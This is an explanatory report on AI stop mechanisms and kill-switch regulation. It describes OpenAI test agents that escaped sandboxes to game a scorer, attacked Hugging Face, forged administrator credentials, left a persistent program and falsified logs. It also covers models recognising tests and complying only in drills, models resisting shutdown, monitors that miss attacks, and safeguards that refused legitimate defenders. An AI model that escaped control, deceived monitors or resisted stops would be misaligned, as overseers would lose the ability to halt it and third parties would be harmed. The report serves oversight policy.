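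California has passed two laws that this system could build on. SB 813 sets up a framework for verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. But auditors usually depend on the companies that hire them. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The report therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself. Wiblin, who strongly supports the plan, warns that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every company in depth.

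The state could order a stop only as a last resort, when the company can't or won't act. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Turkey's Anadolu Agency. The order would take effect at once, but the company could ask a court to block it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. Afterwards, the emergency services office would investigate and update its guidance.

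This order could come earlier than a federal one under the Kill Switch Act, which can only be issued after an incident. Neither order would do much about copies run by third parties. According to Al Bayan, the Californian report acknowledges that models on independent servers are difficult to disable.

### How soon could California act?

The recommendations have no legal force. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation, which he wanted lawmakers to pass before he left office. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that he said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report and that he would issue an executive order the following week so agencies could start preparing. He didn't name the four. Senator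 Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development.

Newsom's timetable was unrealistic. Every pending bill died when the old session ended on 30 November, as the legislative expert Chris Micheli explains in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). The new Legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then adjourn until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law".

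By default, a law that California passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Lawmakers could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses. If Becerra called a special session, a law passed there by a simple majority would take effect about three months after the session ended.

Congress could also limit what states can require. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas that include third-party audits. A state might then be able to require a company to have a stop, but not to let an outsider check it. A revised outline by one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, would let states keep stricter laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that no bill text had followed.

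### The four rules compared

| | EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | California's SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act | California's 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Enacted, postponed | Vetoed in September 2024 | Bill in a House committee | Not law |
| Who must act | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train, and operators of large computing clusters | Companies earning $500 million or more from systems that cost over $100 million in computing | Large AI developers, with the state as a backstop |
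| What must stop | One high-risk system, in a safe state | Training, the model and its modified versions, if the developer controls them | Inference, access, chosen users or patterns of use, and the system | Training, agents and access |
| Date | December 2027 or August 2028 | Before training began | Rules 90 days after enactment, then yearly | January 2028 by default if passed in 2027 |
| Measure | None stated | "Promptly" | None stated | For state standards to define |
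| Test | Provider's own, before sale | Yearly outside audit, no required drill | Audit after an emergency order | Periodic independent tests |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Up to 10% of training cost for a first violation that caused or threatened serious harm, then 30% | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | For lawmakers to set, with possible court limits on development |
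| Classification | Codifying for most software, technology-based for physical systems | Codifying | Mostly codifying, technology-based for patterns of use | Codifying for basic stops, possibly forcing for models that resist |

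## Which AI stopping abilities are still missing?

Two events in 2026 illustrate what AI companies can and can't yet stop. In June, Anthropic withdrew two AI models from customers worldwide within hours of a government order. In July, OpenAI's agents spent days breaking into another company's computers before OpenAI noticed. OpenAI began stopping the agents after an alert on 19 July, but took ten days from that alert to shut down the last known copy from the model family mainly responsible.

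The table lists seven abilities that a stop rule might require and how far each existed in early December 2026.

| Ability | Does it exist? | What a rule requiring it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Stop serving a hosted model | Yes | Codifying |
| Suspend chosen users or abilities | In part | Codifying for accounts, technology-based for nationality, forcing for reliably disabling one ability |
| Hand dependent services to a fallback | In part | Technology-based for simple requests, forcing for agents in the middle of a task |
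| Find and halt every agent a developer is running | In part | Technology-based for listing and halting agents, forcing for reliably noticing misbehavior |
| Stop a system that works against the stop | Nobody has shown it | Forcing |
| Halt copies that others hold | With cloud partners, but not after release | Codifying for partners, out of reach for released weights without new hardware |
| Prove to an outsider that the stop happened | Only for public services | Forcing for internal systems |

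### Withdrawing a hosted model

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

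The order relied on export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article by Alan Rozenshtein, describes the order as the first use of export controls against a live AI model. Rozenshtein considers it unsettled whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export.

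The two sides also disagreed about the danger. The government believed someone had found a way around a model's safeguards (a jailbreak) that could help build a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Anthropic obeyed anyway, disabling both models while keeping its others available. Fortune (2026) reported at 12:25 a.m. that the company had disabled the two models late on Friday, so the shutdown took less than seven hours after the order arrived. The technical work may have taken much less time, since Anthropic also had to read the order and decide how to comply.

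A company can withdraw a model from customers worldwide in one evening. This is the easiest kind of stop because it doesn't delete the model's weights or end the developer's own use of the model.

### Stopping some users and not others

Anthropic had no way to shut off Fable 5 only for the users covered by the Commerce Department's order, so it shut the model off for everyone. Americans lost access for almost three weeks, although the order didn't require cutting them off. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

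An AI company can usually see a customer's account, payment details and internet address. These show roughly where someone is, but a Canadian living in Ohio looks much like any other customer in Ohio. A business may also send requests from thousands of employees through one account without telling the AI company who they are.

A rule requiring nationality checks would be technology-based, since banks already inspect passports when people open accounts. Much of the burden would be customers' loss of privacy. Anthropic would have had to collect documents in advance from a very large number of people, many of whom would have objected.

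Selecting by organization is easier. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations on 26 June, two weeks after the order, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. So even this simpler selection wasn't available on the night Anthropic needed it.

Disabling one of a model's abilities is harder than suspending a user. A model's skill at attacking software isn't in a separate part that engineers can remove, and it overlaps with the skill programmers use to fix software. Companies instead screen requests and answers and block those that look dangerous, but screening can miss dangerous requests and block harmless ones. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it admits that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad.

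Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff sent records of the July attack on its systems to commercial AI models for analysis. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. A regulator that ordered companies to disable hacking abilities in an emergency might therefore hinder some of the people responding to it.

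### Keeping dependent services running

When a company stops a model, people who rely on it need a fallback, another model or procedure that can take over. In June, Anthropic's customers could switch to its older models. After Fable 5 returned, some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, fell back to the older Opus 4.8 (RANE, 2026). So a company can already move work from one of its models to another.

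Switching to another model works well enough for a single question, where the worst result is usually a poorer answer. It works less well when an agent is halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database. The replacement would need to know which records the first agent had moved and whether any of the work was wrong. It might also respond differently to instructions written for the original model. Sometimes the safest fallback would be to undo the unfinished work and hand the task to a person.

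A fallback model from the same company is useless if an order covers all of that company's models. Hugging Face avoided depending on any AI company by analyzing the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers. It advises other organizations to vet such a model before they need it.

This is good advice for keeping a service running, but it makes stopping AI systems harder. The developer of GLM-5.2 couldn't have halted Hugging Face's copy. A rule that pushed hospitals and banks to prepare fallbacks would probably lead some of them to choose models that nobody else can switch off.

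### Finding every agent

The July incident began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran the agents in sandboxes, computing environments isolated from the internet and other systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.

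Many of those agents looked for ways to cheat. They broke out through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and about 1,200 agents used it to exchange messages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident makes it possible to work out how long detection and containment took.

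| Event | Date (UTC) | Time since the agents reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet | 8 July, 00:06 | |
| A Hugging Face server first gives them internal data | 11 July, 04:38 | 3 days |
| Hugging Face cuts off their access | 13 July | 5 days |
| OpenAI's monitoring raises the alert that leads to the stop | 19 July, 12:03 | 11½ days |
| OpenAI begins stopping the test runs | 19 July, 17:37 | Almost 12 days |
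| Staff report that all work using the main model's family has shut down | 23 July | 15 days |
| OpenAI finds and shuts down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from that family | 29 July | 21 days |

OpenAI didn't end the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents' runs finished on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and her colleagues couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were, so it couldn't ask anyone to stop them. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

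The alert on 19 July concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI. Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later. In that time, agents took control of an underlying server and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The two companies did not realize that they were probably investigating the same incident until 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

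OpenAI had also passed up earlier chances to act. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led responders to the same cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff told them they didn't need to stop it. In early July OpenAI found that agents had taken over Artifactory, so it rebuilt the service and resumed testing. The agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on.

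OpenAI already had the technical means to stop the test on 27 June, so a faster off switch wouldn't have changed what happened. It needed a rule about when staff must use the existing switch.

OpenAI is expanding a system that monitors its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out while working. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting dangerous activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI ultimately wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

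If OpenAI meets both targets, it would pause a dangerous run about an hour after the monitor spots it. The company believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for. Wijk and her colleagues also weren't asked to check its safeguards or planned fixes.

Monitoring can also miss things. Anthropic tested a similar system on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Axios reports that the system missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI systems can do. July's events support this view, since OpenAI could halt the test within hours once its staff had decided to.

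In August, OpenAI still couldn't find and halt everything from one place. It was developing a company-wide tool to identify and stop tests by the type of agent or task. Cloud companies already keep lists of the jobs running on their machines, so a rule requiring such a tool would probably be technology-based. Detecting nearly every misbehaving agent would take new research.

### A system that works against the stop

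Researchers have found that AI models sometimes interfere with attempts to shut them down. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* mentions one such study from Berkeley. The behavior of the July agents suggests what a stop might have to overcome, although they were trying to get a passing score rather than avoid being stopped. Wijk and her colleagues found that when agents reasoned about falsifying their records, they always aimed to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

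In an introduction with Wiblin to his lecture series, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher and OpenAI Foundation board member, argues that the hack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles or try to take over completely. OpenAI's success in stopping these agents is therefore weak evidence that it could stop agents that did those things.

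Some of the agents' methods would help agents resist being stopped. They stole the key Artifactory used to sign digital passes and used it to forge administrator passes, so deleting one administrator account wouldn't have kept them out. They also left the stolen key material in storage, and it was still there after they were halted. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found it and regained administrator access.

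The agents also planted a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. A program like this keeps running after its author stops, until someone finds and deletes it.

Salesforce-owned MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, an agent or a whole account. It also blocks the credentials an agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. This may be true for an agent that depends on credentials under MuleSoft's control. But the July agents found other people's passwords on the public internet and forged their own passes, so blocking the credentials OpenAI had issued to them wouldn't have been enough to stop them.

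Engineers know some of what a stronger stop mechanism would need. The controls should run on separate machines, with separate credentials that no agent can reach, and staff should be able to cut a data center's network and power from outside. These measures work while the system is still inside that data center. Nobody has shown how to verify that a capable system hasn't copied itself or left working programs elsewhere, so a rule requiring that verification would be technology-forcing.

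### Copies on other people's computers

Developers often let cloud companies run their models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's models, and the June suspension of Fable 5 evidently reached their platforms, because Anthropic had to restore the model there afterward. A developer can arrange by contract for these companies to halt a model on request. This needs no new technology, but it depends on the companies responding quickly.

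A developer can't shut down copies of a model after releasing its weights, because anyone can download the files and run the model on a computer disconnected from the internet. The developer can take the files off its website, but this doesn't affect the copies people already have. Users can also retrain or compress a model, so investigators searching for exact copies would miss the altered ones.

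Carmakers can recall cars partly because each car has an identification number and a registered owner. Copying a car also costs about as much as building it, whereas copying model weights costs almost nothing. A developer could add an expiry date to the software that runs the model, but users control that software and could remove the date or write their own software.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control over them, and a stricter deadline won't change that. A government that wants to be able to stop a model everywhere has to restrict its release. Stolen weights pose the same problem, so preventing theft is part of being able to stop a system. After the July incident, OpenAI moved its copies of the main model into restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them.

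### What chips could add

A large model needs many specialized chips to run at a useful speed, and few companies can make them. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a 2024 paper in which academic and industry researchers called AI hardware "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and therefore a good place for governments to intervene. Software lacks these properties once people have copied it.

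One proposal is to verify where chips are by timing their replies. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. A signal travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond through optical fiber. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Measurements from several servers narrow down the chip's location.

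This could show officials which country a chip is in and help them find its operator, but it wouldn't show what the chip was running or stop anything by itself.

An operating license would give more control. An AI chip would work only while it held a valid digital license, which an authority would have to renew. The Center for a New American Security, a research organization, proposed chips of this kind in 2024. Similarly, phones and game consoles already block software that lacks a valid digital signature.

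If a chip's license lasts a week, a dangerous system could keep running for up to a week after the licensing authority refuses to renew it. An hour-long license would stop the system much sooner, but an hour's failure at the authority could then halt every data center that depends on it. A simple license also applies to the whole chip, so it can't stop one model while leaving a hospital's software running on the same chip.

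These controls were immature in 2025 and 2026. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. That August, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued that chips shouldn't contain kill switches because hackers could exploit them. By December 2025, it had developed optional location software for its customers. Licensing was further behind. Axios reported in September 2026 that existing versions would still need hardening against sophisticated workarounds, and that countries would need to coordinate to put the licensing mechanism in every cutting-edge chip.

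Nvidia's worry is reasonable, because a license relies on a secret signing key and the July agents stole and used that kind of key. Someone who stole a licensing authority's key could keep banned chips running. Even a secure scheme wouldn't cover chips companies had already bought, or small models that run on ordinary computers.

A law requiring secure licensing by a distant date would be technology-forcing, but it would have to apply to chipmakers as well as AI companies. Regulators likewise needed a separate rule to make the oil industry supply unleaded petrol for cars with catalytic converters.

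### Proving that a stop happened

Any customer can confirm that a company has withdrawn a public model by sending it a question and seeing whether it answers. Millions of people could check Anthropic's claim this way in June. The main model involved in OpenAI's July case was for internal research only, so nobody outside the company could run the same check.

OpenAI's own staff had trouble confirming that they had stopped everything. On 23 July they reported that all work using the model's family had shut down, but six days later the company found another version still running. An outsider who received the first report could not have spotted the mistake. A company can prove that it stopped a particular run by showing the run's records, but proving that no other copy is running requires a complete list of its computers and what each is doing.

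The outside investigators had good access by the industry's standards. Two people from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. But their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes. They couldn't question the main model, and they had to take OpenAI's word that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The Decoder reports that METR wants broader investigations after such incidents, and that these could take weeks or months.

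Agents may also falsify the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the records contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The examples they found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden falsification. OpenAI reports that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different runs or different logs. Either way, an inspector should prefer records made by equipment that the agents can't reach.

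Chips could provide some of those records. Some AI chips can already sign a statement of what software they have loaded, which an outsider can check without trusting the operator. The signed statement shows what one chip is doing but not whether the company has other chips elsewhere, so an inspector would also need a reliable register of chips, and perhaps a way to compare the register with a data center's electricity use.

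An agreement between countries to halt AI development would need even stronger proof, because each government would suspect the others of hiding data centers. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian lawmakers that "we're not there yet" on the capability to verify and enforce such an agreement, and urged them to help build it.

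## Can an AI stop be tested as exhaust is?

An emissions test measures a car's exhaust, for example at 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, and the car passes if the reading is within the limit. None of the AI stop rules sets a numerical limit like that. A regulator could write one fairly easily, but the test results would be harder to trust than an exhaust reading, because an AI system may behave differently in a drill than in an emergency and the company holds most of the evidence.

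### What a stop standard could measure

A standard could use five measures, one of which is how long a stop takes. Companies have reported rough times for real stops, but no company appears to have published results for the other four measures.

| Measure | How an examiner would take it | Closest figure so far |
|---|---|---|
| Time from order to halt | Time from the order until the last run it covers ends | Under seven hours for Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 |
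| Share of running copies halted | Compare the copies running before and after the order | None |
| Share of stops that succeed | Count successes over many drills | None |
| Harm to dependent services | Count failed requests and abandoned tasks, and time the switch to a fallback | Only the length of one outage, almost three weeks for Fable 5 |
| Time to independent confirmation | Time from the halt until an outsider has verified it | None, though any customer could check a public model within minutes |

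The measured stopping time depends heavily on when the clock starts. In July OpenAI shut down the last known copy ten days after the alert and 21 days after its agents first reached the internet. A standard should start the clock at the order to stop and time detection separately, since a company that can shut down an AI quickly may still be slow to detect a problem.

A standard that measured only speed would reward abrupt stops. Cutting the power to a data center is quick, but it leaves every customer's task half finished. So a regulator might require a company to halt 99% of running copies within ten minutes and the rest within an hour, while keeping the share of abandoned tasks below a set limit. These figures are only examples, because nobody has the data to choose good ones.

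An examiner needs a complete list of copies to calculate the share that were halted. A company that overlooked a copy, as OpenAI did in July, could honestly report that it had halted 100%.

### How many drills are enough?

Suppose a stop fails with probability p each time. The chance that it works in n independent drills in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that a stop is at least 99% reliable, the company needs enough drills that a stop failing 1% of the time would have at most a 5% chance of getting through them all:

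0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The company therefore needs 299 drills without a failure. It needs 2,995 to show 99.9% reliability. At one drill a month, 299 drills would take almost 25 years.

Allowing no failures is harsh on companies with good stops. A stop that is 99.9% reliable has only a 74% chance of passing 299 drills without a failure. If the regulator allows one failure, the company needs 473 drills to show 99% reliability, but the same stop passes 92% of the time. Allowing a failure or two also gives companies less reason to hide one.

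The drills have to be independent too. Suppose a company runs thirty drills a day for ten days and changes its setup only overnight. If failures come from the setup, such as an expired password, the 300 drills amount to only ten independent tests. If all ten succeeded, the company could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 26%.

An examiner can learn more from each drill by recording how long it took. If the limit is ten minutes, twenty drills of about three minutes each show a comfortable margin, while twenty of nine and a half minutes would be worrying. Timing the drills makes them more like exhaust tests, which measure a quantity for every car. But some rare failures can't be predicted from earlier drill times. For example, a stop that has always taken three minutes may not work at all if agents take over the administrator accounts.

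### When the system recognizes the drill

These calculations assume that a drill resembles an emergency. Now suppose a system would make 10% of real stops fail, but it recognizes 90% of drills and complies in those. Only the unrecognized drills can fail, so the failure rate in drills is

0.10 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.01

The stop fails in 1% of drills but 10% of the time when it is needed. A company that ran 100 drills would have about a 37% chance of seeing no failures, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. More drills would make the estimate of the 1% rate more precise but would not reveal the 10% rate.

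An examiner who knew how often the system recognized drills could correct for it. If the system recognizes 90% of drills, real stops fail ten times as often as drills. To show that fewer than 1% of real stops would fail, the company must then show that fewer than 0.1% of drills do, which takes 2,995 drills instead of 299. If the system recognizes 99% of drills, the company needs almost 30,000. If it recognizes every drill, no number of drills can show whether it would resist a real stop.

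An AI system's ability to detect a drill matters only for failures that depend on the system's behavior. A broken network link or an absent engineer makes the stop fail whether or not the system detects the drill. Drills are therefore still a good test of a company's equipment and staff, even where they are a poor test of a system that might resist.

### How well models recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models. They collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model to classify them. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

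The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones, although Anthropic's oldest model in the comparison was also its smallest. In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents using tools. Their study used different records, so the two sets of scores can't show how fast the ability is growing.

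An AUROC of 0.89 doesn't mean that a model recognizes 89% of drills, so an examiner can't put these scores into the calculation above. None of the tests was a stop drill. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not look for one while working. They treat their scores as an upper limit for this reason, but that assumes the models answered honestly and the questions were well chosen. Questions chosen for one model lowered the measured score of another by as much as 0.08.

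Models sometimes write, unprompted, that they may be being tested. In 2025 the evaluation group Apollo Research tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for scheming, which means covertly working against its developers. In some of these tests, the model reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it.

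In the more worrying experiments, altering models' internal signals of test awareness changed their safety-related behavior. So recognizing a test can affect what a model does, at least in some settings. Nobody has shown that a model complies with stop drills and resists real stops, but an examiner shouldn't assume that a good drill record rules this out.

The gap between drills and emergencies also shrinks if the system mistakes emergencies for drills, because it then complies in both. Companies can make this more likely by sending the same command through the same channel every time, so that the system can't distinguish a drill from an emergency by the order alone.

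### Test recognition that nobody designed

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect the emissions test, so investigators could look for the code and ask who had ordered it. A model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it to. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model that picks up on signs of a grader may score better. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that in Apollo's joint work with OpenAI, models increasingly favored a grader's preferences over users' instructions as this training continued.

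The law could treat this kind of recognition in two ways. The English High Court read the European emissions rule as requiring a purpose of doing better in the test, and a similar rule for stops would probably not cover unintended recognition. The American rule depends mainly on whether emission controls weaken in normal use. Applied to stops, that approach would cover a system that complied only in drills, whatever its developer intended.

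But a carmaker can delete a defeat device, while no AI company knows how to reliably remove a model's ability to recognize tests. Fining companies for the ability itself would punish them for something they can't fully prevent and discourage them from looking for it. It would be fairer to require companies to measure this ability and report it alongside their drill results, as Li and colleagues recommend for safety tests in general. A company that knew about a gap and concealed it would deserve the same treatment as Volkswagen.

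A developer could also train a model on the drill and describe this as ordinary safety training. The model would then stop in every official test but might not stop elsewhere. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies whether models resist shutdown. He argues that outsiders need employee-level access, including to training data and test logs, to find out whether a developer has trained a model to do well on a shutdown test.

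Examiners can make this harder by changing the drills. In a 13 November paper described by Business Standard, Anthropic recommends new and varied test data because a model may have seen old test questions in training. This seems to conflict with the Chrysler court's demand for repeatable tests. A regulator could largely satisfy both by publishing the scoring rules and the range of possible conditions, then drawing each drill's conditions at random. Two companies might get different drills on a given day, but over many drills they would face the same mix.

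### Drills that nobody expects

An unannounced drill can surprise the staff, the AI system or both. Surprising the staff is easy and useful. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where the company is based, and OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. A drill on a Tuesday afternoon, with the responsible engineers waiting at their desks, would have shown a much faster response.

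Even if the date of a drill is kept secret, an artificial task or an unusually tidy computer network can reveal to the system that it is being tested. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research as saying it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. The most convincing solution is to test the stop on systems that are doing real work.

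Other companies already switch off live equipment on purpose. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down some of its working servers at random during office hours, so engineers have to design a service that survives the loss. An AI developer that ran 100,000 agents a day could halt one in every 300 at random, which would give it more than 330 drills a day. Each drill would stop real work, so the agents would have no artificial scenario to recognize. The developer would have to choose tasks that it could safely restart.

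Halting one agent at a time doesn't show that a company can halt all of them at once, or that it can stop agents that are cooperating, as the July agents were. To show that, the company needs to run a few large drills. It could move 1% of its customers to a fallback model for an hour, count the failed requests and abandoned tasks, and then repeat the drill with a larger share. Hospitals and other critical users would need advance notice or an exemption. The company would also have to keep these notices away from its agents, since an agent that handles a customer's email could read one.

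A company should find out whether its stop can cope with resistance before a live system resists. It can do this by instructing a model to evade the stop inside a sealed environment. The test can reveal weaknesses in the controls even if the model knows it is being tested, because it has been told to try to escape. But if the stop holds, the test shows only that it withstood the methods this model tried.

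### What examiners can see

The West Virginia researchers who exposed Volkswagen's emissions could test its cars with portable instruments without the company's permission. Outsiders can test a public AI service in much the same way, but they need the company's permission to see its internal systems.

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organizations whose staff would work inside the company.

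| Organization | What it will examine | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months, with agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with the scope of a second assessment still undecided |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
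| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI and the four organizations have not described a stop drill in any of these assignments. Apollo's assignment comes closest, since a model that subverts its controls might also resist being stopped.

The access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance, but can ask to speak to others. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.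 The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organizations but notes that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

The limits matter for a stop test because an examiner could hardly measure how staff respond to an order if the company chose which staff the examiner met. Slack messages would show when people first noticed a problem and how long they argued about it. An examiner who read only OpenAI's written procedures would not have learned that on-call staff had let the cybersecurity test continue in June.

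On the other hand, a stop examiner needs less of what companies most want to protect. To time a halt, the examiner needs a complete list of running jobs, the right to choose when the halt happens, and records from equipment that the agents can't alter, but not the model weights or the training code. The examiner needs access to training data only to check whether the developer trained the model to pass the drill.

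Examiners also need freedom to report what they find. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to examine OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI accompanied them on site and received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The examiners found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this. They also couldn't say where OpenAI had made redactions.

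The November terms are better in this respect. OpenAI can still ask for redactions, but Apollo and Transluce may explain publicly how the redactions affect their conclusions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), OpenAI also agreed not to withhold information from Apollo just because it is unfavorable. Transluce will list the access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused.

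Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants assessors to allow time for repairs before they publish. This delay is reasonable for the details of a flaw, which could help an agent or a thief defeat the stop. The case for delaying publication of how long the stop took or whether it worked is weaker.

Sometimes an examiner won't see enough to reach a conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale fear Apollo's assessment could be inconclusive for this reason. A stop rule should treat an inconclusive examination as a failure if the company caused it by refusing access. Otherwise a company with a bad stop would benefit from showing the examiner very little. Carmakers don't have this option, since they can't sell a car until the EPA has certified it.

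### Who chooses the examiner

An auditor with excellent access may still go easy on a company that can choose not to invite it back, a pressure METR's Rif Saurous described to California's Senate. If state officials assigned the auditors, companies couldn't choose them but would still pay their fees, plus a surcharge that CalMatters says would fund a public computing project.

Refusing payment doesn't remove the pressure on an evaluator. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI must approve the staff it sends and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment, so it has something to lose by annoying OpenAI. None of this shows that Transluce will soften its findings, and its promise to publish refused requests should help.

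Goodfire's ties to OpenAI are closer. Its tools are supposed to help OpenAI improve its models as well as assess them, and thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An organization in that position can do valuable research, but it would be a poor choice to certify a stop.

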